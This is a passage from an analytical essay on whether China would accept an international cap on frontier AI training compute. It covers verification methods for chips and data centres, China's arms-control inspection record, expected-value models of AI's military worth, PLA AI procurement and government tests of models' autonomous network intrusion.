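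Some AI companies are now discussing limits based on the model itself rather than on compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Between countries, a limit on loss would bind whoever had the better model, however little compute it took. China could catch up to the limit, and the United States couldn't use better methods to move past it, so of all these limits it probably helps the trailing country the most. Inspectors would also find it much harder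 to check than a data center full of chips.

### What the two readings predict

If the cap were set at 10^27, both the instrumental and socialization readings predict that China would sign, provided that inspection isn't too intrusive. The cap would not restrict China for about four years, but it might stop an American training run within months. China would sign to gain that advantage on the instrumental reading, and because signing is an easy way to look responsible on the socialization reading. Because both readings predict a signature, it would be very little evidence of why China signs agreements.

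The 10^26 cap also looks attractive on the instrumental reading, perhaps more so, because it would immediately hold back the largest American models. The two readings imply different behavior from around 2028, when Chinese developers would reach the cap. On the instrumental reading, China would then ask for a higher cap, interpret the rules generously or prepare to leave, unless American restraint was still worth more to it than the models it was giving up. On the socialization reading, officials who had spent two years defending the cap in public should accept some loss to keep it. Firm Chinese compliance in 2029 would therefore be much better evidence of socialization than a firm signature in 2027, which either reading could explain.

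A cap of 10^25 would constrain China immediately, because it would forbid successors to Kimi K3 unless better methods made up for the missing compute. If the instrumental reading is right, China would bargain hard, probably over chips more than over the cap itself, since the Americans would be giving up more but would keep their surplus hardware. China might well sign only if it got relief from the export controls. If the socialization reading is right, the agreement's sponsors matter more. A broad group of countries that includes the developing world should be able to persuade China more easily than Washington alone could, and China should be less insistent on a side payment.

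The two readings differ most on a cap at 10^24. With American models still in use and the export controls still in place, the instrumental reading predicts that China would refuse, because it would lose a lot economically and make its second place permanent. The socialization reading makes a signature more plausible if, as with the test ban, most other governments had joined and China stood out as the obstacle. But it doesn't predict one with much confidence, because no large group of countries is demanding such a cap today, and without that demand refusing would bring little shame.

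Even China's signature on a cap of 10^24 would be ambiguous if its leaders had come to fear superintelligence. A better test would be whether China would sign if its leaders didn't seem especially afraid and it got no relief from chip restrictions.

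## Dual use and inspection

China could find a cap acceptable and still refuse the inspections that come with it. How intrusive those inspections would have to be depends partly on the technology. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, for example, but not what a chemical plant is making.

### Two kinds of dual use

Nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, so knowing that AI is "dual use" doesn't help much in judging whether states could control it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) splits the idea into two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same development process, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can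 become the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish because merchant ships don't have their guns or armor. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organizations. It tends to be high for cheap technologies with many uses, such as drones, and low for expensive ones with few, such as nuclear reactors.

Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so inspectors need closer access. High integration makes that access more dangerous to the host, because inspectors will see things unrelated to the agreement. States can often cope with one of these problems, but when they face both, an agreement needs close inspection that is too dangerous for either side to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

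To test the idea, they listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They used historical case studies to score each one high or low on both dimensions, then looked at which ones states had managed to limit. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 make 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements without much trouble over dual use. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on spying or restricted where inspectors could go. |
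| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including chemical weapons and the production of nuclear material. Some agreements brought intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

The one exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

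Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington demanded inspections of both. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

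Early satellites had narrow purposes that were easy to recognize, but later spacecraft were harder to classify, because one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1978 the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might pose an unacceptable risk by revealing too much about other American space systems.

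The dead zone contains only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves. But the timing supports their argument. The superpowers signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalled, so bad relations can't fully explain the stall.

### Where a training run belongs

Vaynman and Volpe scored chemical and biological technology, but their nuclear case covers the production of bomb material, not testing, and they did not score frontier AI training. The table below adds nuclear testing and frontier training, and shows whether outsiders can tell the forbidden activity from permitted ones, which is what matters for a treaty.

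| Activity | Can outsiders recognize a violation? | What else would inspectors see? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Usually, from the shaking of the ground. Very small or muffled explosions are the exception. | Little civilian activity, but possibly secrets about warheads |
| Chemical weapons | Rarely. Ordinary chemical plants can use much of the same equipment. | Little about the armed forces, a lot about a large industry |
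| Biological weapons | Rarely. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. | A lot about medicine and industry, and possibly about defenses against germ warfare |
| Frontier training | They can see a large data centre, but not what it computes. | Commercial secrets, and possibly military and intelligence work on the same chips |

The test ban avoids most of the dual-use problem because it forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. If China had kept its exemption for "peaceful" explosions, inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of each one. A compute cap similarly limits large training runs whether the model is meant for an army or a bank, so inspectors don't have to work out who will use it.

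Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden run from permitted uses of the same chips. A cluster of 50,000 chips needs a lot of power and cooling, which is visible from space. But the chips could be training a new model, answering questions from millions of users, or simulating the climate. A data centre gives off heat in every case, so detecting that heat would not reveal a violation, whereas monitoring stations outside China could detect a banned ozone-depleting gas in the air.

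Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of military use would be hidden in the software, and states would refuse to reveal that software because it might serve many other purposes. But this forecast concerns military applications, and a cap on training would not require anyone to separate military from civilian AI. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They leave both out of their main test, partly because states had little reason to limit them. Their work is therefore a serious warning about a compute cap, but it does not prove that one is impossible.

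*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, which seems about right. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how others use AI than to limit who has it. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

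### Showing enough, but not too much

The condition for a deal in an earlier section applies when states watch each other only from outside. Coe and Vaynman also consider the case where one state lets the other in. Access raises the chance of detecting a violation, but it can also reveal where the host is weak. The host must be open enough that it would not gain by cheating, but not so open that the inspecting state learns enough to prefer attacking, sabotaging or outbuilding it to keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum the host can safely allow.

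Suppose that a cap deters cheating only if inspectors have at least a 60 percent chance of catching a hidden run. Suppose also that any access giving them more than a 50 percent chance would expose too much. No inspection system will then satisfy both sides. If better sensors reveal less and raise the tolerable level to 70 percent, anything between 60 and 70 will do. (These numbers are invented.)

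In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The host could allow enough inspection to make cheating hopeless. So on this theory, the main obstacle to arms control is the other information that inspectors learn.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. If China refused access to a data centre, other governments could easily make the same mistake.

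The trade-off is harsher for closed states, where the government controls the press and keeps its affairs secret, because a visit may reveal corruption, the state of the economy or disagreements within the army. Inspectors learn little that isn't already known in countries where the press is free and private companies own the relevant sites. China is a closed state, but many of its largest data centres belong to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which makes them less sensitive than arms factories.

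### Counting the chips

Monitors would probably begin with new chips, because so few factories make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. The two writers would have production halted at any factory where this was impossible.

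That rule would mainly affect China, because Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories. Inspectors there would learn how many chips Huawei makes and what share of them work, which American officials would want to know when they set export controls.

Existing chips are harder to deal with because China would have to declare the smuggled ones too, which would mean admitting to the smuggling and perhaps exposing the people who did it. A workable treaty might need an amnesty for hardware that countries declare by a certain date.

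Inspectors could count chips by hand and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately. A cheaper check is to demand at short notice that an owner return a particular chip. An owner who had secretly sold it would find that difficult. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates these requests as novel and relatively invasive.

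A chip could also prove its location remotely. Servers in known places would send it signals and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai can't answer a server in Singapore as quickly as a nearby chip could. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this. The method would reveal only the chip's general location, so it would expose much less than a visit.

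### Finding the data centres

If a country hides some chips, others have to find the building that holds them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this quickly gets harder as the building gets smaller. Satellites can reliably detect a site with 10,000 H100s because it uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

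These sizes strongly affect where a cap can be set. The times below assume the chips run at ordinary speed and are in use half the time.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 8 months | 6 years | 63 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

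To break a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a government would need either a cluster large enough that satellites can normally find it or a very long run on a smaller one. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, which a government could break by running a shipping container of chips for eight months. A lower cap therefore requires a more intrusive search for hidden chips.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. A steady load of 10 megawatts shows up in a power company's records, but it could also come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. Intelligence agencies could also use informants and intercepted messages, but nobody outside them knows how much that would help.

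Satellite pictures reveal almost nothing new about the host, since other countries take them anyway. A complete register of data centres is more sensitive because it would show an enemy which buildings to bomb or sabotage in a war, including small ones it might otherwise never find.

### Letting inspectors in

Inspectors inside a data centre can check the number of chips, watch the cables and make sure that machines declared idle are switched off, and they could also interview staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways of checking what large clusters do. Three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) depend on people and need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Whistleblowing would probably work less well in China than in the United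 States, because a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take an enormous risk.

Even without reading any code, inspectors could hardly avoid learning a lot that they might not be looking for. Daley's list includes how fast a country could mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training.

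### Proving what the chips computed

The hardest step is to show that the chips in a declared data centre did not carry out a forbidden run. One method is to account for the chips' time. The operator records every job, and inspectors repeat some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the operator has accounted for those hours. Inspectors then check whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a violation.

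On the table's assumptions, an H100 performs 1.8×10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. The operator would have to account for about 94 percent of those hours to rule out a run of that size. The share would be 37 percent for a cap of 10^26 and more than 99 percent for a cap of 10^24.

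If developers can spread one training run over many sites, inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. A training run of 10^26 operations would use a third of one percent of those chips' time in a year. Spreading a run over distant sites wastes some chip time, but the methods are improving.

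Repeating the jobs also requires a small data centre that neither side can secretly tamper with or spy on, and nobody has built one yet. Without such a centre, one country would have to hand its code and data to the other.

Other methods monitor the chips from outside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises training as something else, or published how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

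Inspectors might also put devices on the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the traffic so that both sides can check it later against what the operator declared. The design is schematic and does not address undeclared chips.

A simpler idea is to make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry answers to users, but not the huge updates that chips exchange while training a large model together. This would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, so it might suit a secretive government. But 128 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in six months without any outside connection. They would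 need about 50 years for 10^26 FLOP, so the method works much better for a high cap than for a low one.

Eventually, chips might count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the owner may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it. If the companies started now, they would reach that point in 2032 at the earliest. Ansari concludes that the tools most necessary for a treaty are also the least mature. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long term, but they too expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

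A cap signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, though the country being inspected would find this less welcome than the country inspecting it.

Better technology won't necessarily end the argument, either. Daley warns that software that can spot a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, the timing of a laboratory's reports might show how often it runs experiments. The other side can store the records and analyze them years later with stronger AI. A government that expects this will release less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads to demands for more access. Daley thinks negotiators should test in advance how much each device reveals beyond whether a country is complying, and let the inspected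 side see what the device collected.

### China's record with inspectors

In the test-ban talks, China fought hard over who could order an inspection and on what evidence. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report summarized by Stanford University, lists possible abuse of inspections as one of the two issues on which China held firm in the final stage.

ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the bargaining over how inspections would be approved. A council of 51 states would vote on each request for an inspection. The United States disliked having to ask the council at all and refused to go beyond a simple majority of 26 votes. China wanted two thirds, or 34, and calculated that 30 was the fewest that would stop the Americans and their allies from pushing through an inspection regardless of the evidence. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept roughly 30 if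 China let states support their requests with their own intelligence. The United States finally gave way because it wanted China's signature, and the chairman changed a text that he had already declared final.

The result was exactly halfway between the two positions, which suggests a political bargain more than a technical judgment. Daley recalls a similar case in 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, though neither number was based on seismology.

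China has been more willing to accept sensors that measure only one thing. It hosts 12 monitoring facilities under the nuclear test ban treaty, according to the CTBTO, which certified four of them in 2017. A seismic station records ground motion and reveals very little else about the country. A similar device for AI that reports only whether a cluster has exceeded the cap would probably be easier for Beijing to accept than a team of foreign engineers.

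The chemical weapons treaty has brought foreign inspectors into China much more often. By the end of 2024 they had made 701 visits, 508 of them to civilian industrial sites, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. No other country has received as many. Most of the other 193 visits probably concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War.

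Part of the reason is the size of China's chemical industry, since more plants mean more visits. China (2025) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, that the industry is the world's largest. The visits continued after relations with Washington worsened. China (2023) reported to the OPCW that it had 75 industrial inspections from 2018 to the end of 2022, or about 15 a year.

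These numbers show that China lets inspectors in. The Chinese government also presents them as proof that it keeps the treaty, but the reports on individual plants are confidential, so outsiders know much less about what the inspectors found. Most visits are also not very intrusive. China reported that inspectors took and analyzed samples in one of the 28 industrial inspections in 2016.

The treaty also lets any member demand a much tougher "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. China accepted this in 1993, three years before it insisted that each test-ban inspection get 30 votes in favor. But no member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether China would allow one at a military base.

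China is far more closed about nuclear weapons. The Additional Protocol it accepted does little to open its own weapons program. The government does not publish how many warheads it has, and foreign estimates rely largely on satellite images. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the verification of nuclear disarmament "notably complex and sensitive". It supports an expert group on the subject if the group has a clear mandate and works by consensus, which would let any member block a conclusion. A country with a small arsenal has a respectable reason for secrecy, because an enemy that knew where all its missiles were might be able to destroy them. That reason is weaker for China now that it has hundreds of warheads and is building more.

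Beijing has already reacted badly to the idea of building monitoring into chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for tracking functions in advanced chips, as well as claims that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

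The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have had another motive, since Washington had just agreed to let H20 sales resume and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the worry is reasonable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends tracking and audits to enforce American export controls, and adds that this would be a chance to test tools for later AI treaties. To Beijing, that looks like a proposal to test treaty inspections by enforcing an embargo against China. Baker and colleagues also list untrusted suppliers among the main weaknesses of monitoring inside chips. China would probably insist on separate devices that both countries had designed and examined, or on putting its own security features into Huawei's chips, which Washington would have to trust.

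### What the chemical inspections prove

On a hopeful reading, the chemical record shows that China will accept foreign inspectors in a huge and commercially valuable industry if everyone else does the same. Chemical companies have secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe note that the industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect them. China could have stalled, but it received more inspections than any other country and created a joint body of several ministries to handle them. If the socialization reading is right, three decades of this should have made inspection a routine part of official work.

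The less hopeful interpretation is that the inspectors see companies' secrets but few of the state's. Inspecting a pesticide factory reveals nothing about submarines or missile silos, but an AI data centre might hold government records, train software for the police, or run simulations for the army. It may also contain smuggled chips. Permanent monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 H100s would also require far more access than an average of about 19 industrial visits a year across the whole country.

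The second, instrumental interpretation fits the wider record better. China accepts inspection where little of military value is at stake, as in chemical plants and the civilian reactors it offers to the IAEA. It bargains hard over inspections near its nuclear test site, and it does not open its nuclear forces to inspection at all. The chemical case still shows that commercial secrecy alone needn't stop China from agreeing to inspections, which matters for AI because companies own many of China's largest AI clusters.

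To check a training compute limit of 10^26 operations, inspectors could concentrate on a fairly small number of large commercial data centres. For a limit of 10^24, they would have to look almost everywhere, including places where China has never admitted foreigners.

American laboratories would face the same exposure, and at first they might have more to lose. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Chinese inspector who read a leading American company's training code could learn methods that Chinese developers now have to discover for themselves, and would still know them if the treaty collapsed. This would be one of the treaty's attractions for China and a reason for American companies and intelligence agencies to oppose it, much as the Reagan administration opposed letting the Soviets inspect American spacecraft.

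Inspections that reveal less would help both countries, but both governments would probably still want to keep foreigners out of their military data centres. One exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 23 days.

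## The uncertain military value of frontier AI

A government that wants to keep inspectors out of a data centre presumably thinks the frontier models trained there could matter in a war, but nobody knows yet how much. China faced less uncertainty when it gave up nuclear tests, because its weapons designers knew what a warhead does and could list the tests they still needed. No general can draw up such a list for AI, because a model trained in 2028 might only help officers write reports faster, or it might help them find enemy submarines that now hide easily.

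In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to the political order. They find that arms control succeeds mostly with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Almost every government has renounced chemical weapons, for example, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. This rule is hard to apply when a technology's military value is unknown, and Lamberth and Scharre think that states may then prefer to keep the option of using it.

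### Refuse, join, or join with a right to leave

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. Option value is the extra benefit of being able to decide later, after learning more. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a classic argument for option value, using the example of wild land. A government that builds on the land can't easily undo the decision, so waiting can be worthwhile even when building appears to have a slightly higher expected value.

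Suppose a state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that frontier AI will help armies only marginally and a 20 percent chance that it will decide wars. The invented numbers below show how much better or worse off the state would be joining a limit than refusing.

| Choice | AI helps at the margin (80%) | AI decides wars (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Join permanently | +2 | −14 | −1.2 |
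| Join with a right to leave | +2 | −4 | +0.8 |

If AI turns out to have marginal military value, the state gains 2 by joining, because it saves money and pleases other governments. If AI turns out to decide wars, the state loses 14 by joining, because it expects that it would probably have won the race. With a right to leave, the state can withdraw once it sees how important AI is, so it loses only 4, as a result of the delay.

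The state won't join an agreement it can't leave, even though it sees an 80% chance that joining would turn out well. The right to leave raises the expected value of joining from −1.2 to +0.8, so the option value is 2. But the other members could leave too, which makes their restraint less reliable. If this cut the gain in the marginal world from 2 to 1, joining would be no better than refusing.

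A state can also stay out for now and join later only if AI proves marginal. If the offer stays open, this is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, twice as much as joining now with a right to leave. Joining now is better only if the state thinks the offer has less than a 50% chance of staying open. A treaty that admits latecomers on the same terms therefore gives governments a reason to wait. The draft by Scher and colleagues would penalize waiting by denying AI chips to countries that stay out, though China makes some of its own.

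### Agreeing before anyone knows who would win

Uncertainty can also make an agreement easier to reach. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argue that people who can't foresee how a rule will affect them have reason to choose one that is acceptable whatever position they end up in. They call this the veil of uncertainty. Card players, for instance, find it easier to agree on the rules before they have seen their cards. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements in 1989.

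Suppose that AI does decide wars, and that, compared with a limit everyone keeps, the winner of an AI race gains 30 units and the loser loses 50, because a defeated country might lose its independence. If each side is equally likely to win, the expected value of racing is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50 = −10, so both rivals would prefer the limit. Only a state with more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning should prefer to race.

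The −14 in the table is for a state that gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning the race, which makes the race worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 14. If the same state thought the odds were even, joining permanently would have an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, and it would sign.

The two arguments are about different kinds of uncertainty. A state that doesn't know how much AI will matter has a reason to wait if it expects to learn more soon, would find a commitment hard to reverse and likes its chances in a race. Rivals have a reason to sign early when they don't know who would win, provided that avoiding a loss matters more to them than winning and they are realistic about their chances. They may not be realistic, since each could believe it has a 70 percent chance of winning even though both can't be right.

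The veil argument also requires a limit that leaves nobody with a decisive lead. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might not meet this condition, because American companies would keep their better existing models. If those models were already good enough to decide a war, China would lose 50 for certain under the cap, but would lose only 34 on average by racing with a 20 percent chance of winning. China could therefore sensibly refuse a cap even if it expected to lose the race.

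States have sometimes banned military technologies early. Lamberth and Scharre's examples include blinding lasers, biological weapons, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases in Antarctica. They suggest that such bans can be easier because armies don't yet rely on the weapon for defense. That is probably right, but governments expected fairly little military benefit from most of what they banned, so the examples are weak evidence about a technology that might decide wars.

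An early ban may also restrict the wrong thing. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, and Germany then released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A cap on computing power could fail in the same way if better training methods let developers build dangerous models under the cap.

There is a similar disagreement about the timing of AI arms control. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, so a treaty could cover systems that are already obsolete by the time negotiators finish it. For now, they favor confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone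 may have. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay, argues for acting sooner, while only about two dozen organizations work at the frontier, essentially because the opportunity to agree on limits will pass. The example suggests that it is right to ask whether the opportunity will pass, but a government that expects to win the race won't mind losing it.

### What the Chinese army expects from AI

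The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization brings modern machines and equipment, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and related technologies. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior official in military science, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). The PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are deliberately vague.

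Two related concepts are clearer. In "system destruction warfare", China's military would paralyze an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts instead of wearing down its forces. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find the weak points to strike. Both depend on processing a lot of information quickly, so better AI could plausibly help a great deal.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products and services that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to find American ships and submarines, recognize people by their faces or gait, make and detect deepfakes, and predict political unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, over distances of more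 than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted AI to help officers make decisions, partly because it considers its officer corps weak.

Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation. In the terms of the example, the PLA is buying options by funding many small projects, and it can spend more on the ones that work. The requests can't show what the PLA finally bought or what it does in secret, and none was for a major weapons system. But they suggest that the PLA hasn't yet settled on what to use AI for.

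Much of this wouldn't need frontier training. A program that recognizes ships in radar images can be far smaller than a leading chatbot, so a cap on the largest training runs wouldn't affect it. Such a cap would affect the army more in planning, intelligence analysis and hacking, where general ability matters. Some requests were already for "large foundation models" that combine text, images, video and speech.

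Chinese specialists have expressed many doubts about military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of them by people affiliated with the PLA. The specialists worried that commanders couldn't explain, predict or control what AI systems did. They also complained that some military records were still on paper and that China, which hadn't fought a war in over four decades, had no recent combat experience to train its systems on. Most of those who compared China with the United States thought the United States was ahead.

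Many of the writers feared that AI could start or escalate a war. They considered even nuclear escalation possible, according to Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where he works. But they generally wanted China to develop military AI, because they thought it offered the best chance of beating a stronger opponent.

These articles are good evidence that the army's optimism has limits, but they appeared before or just as ChatGPT was released, and their complaint that AI can't reason no longer holds. Their writers may not have known about secret programs, and criticizing the army can harm a career in China, so private doubts could be stronger than the published ones. Some obstacles have little to do with model quality. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralized decision-making may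 limit what it gains from AI advice, since officers who have to wait for permission can't do much with a faster answer.

A new technology is attractive to a country that is behind partly because it may upset the existing balance of power. China would need decades to match some American strengths, such as experience in submarine warfare, but AI might let it skip part of that work. This gives Beijing a reason to avoid a permanent limit on frontier AI. It didn't have that reason with nuclear tests, because more testing would mostly have helped China catch up with known designs.

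### What the hacking tests have made clearer

Some of the uncertainty is disappearing, especially in cyber operations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted any weaknesses for the models to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed to beat it in every attempt.

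*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because a single pass mark doesn't show gradual improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smoother rise on a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved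 any challenge in the most difficult group.

These results should make a Chinese planner more confident that frontier AI matters militarily, because an army that plans to paralyze its enemy's communications and command posts has an obvious use for software that breaks into well-protected networks on its own. But breaking into a company's network doesn't show that such software would decide a war. Armed forces watch their networks, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first.

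In the example, this would make the optimistic state less willing to join. Once it thought the chance that AI decides wars was above one third, joining would no longer be worthwhile, even with a right to leave. A state that thought it had even odds of winning would become more willing. The tests also affect the odds of winning, because the models that did so well are American. China therefore has more reason to want a limit that stops the next American models and to refuse one that leaves it permanently behind the current ones. Washington has less reason to offer the limit that China would want.

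### What earlier restraints cost China

China has accepted or backed several restraints on new military technology, and none required it to give up much. The ban on blinding lasers is the oldest of these and the only treaty. It forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre point out that it restricts a laser's intended use, not technical features such as its power. Armies can therefore still use lasers to find targets, guide bombs and damage an enemy's sensors, even if this accidentally blinds someone.

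When governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, the Chinese state arms company Norinco was marketing a portable laser called the ZM-87, and listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its uses. China made a real but small concession by giving it up, because an army can stop a soldier in many other ways and nobody expected blinding lasers to decide a war.

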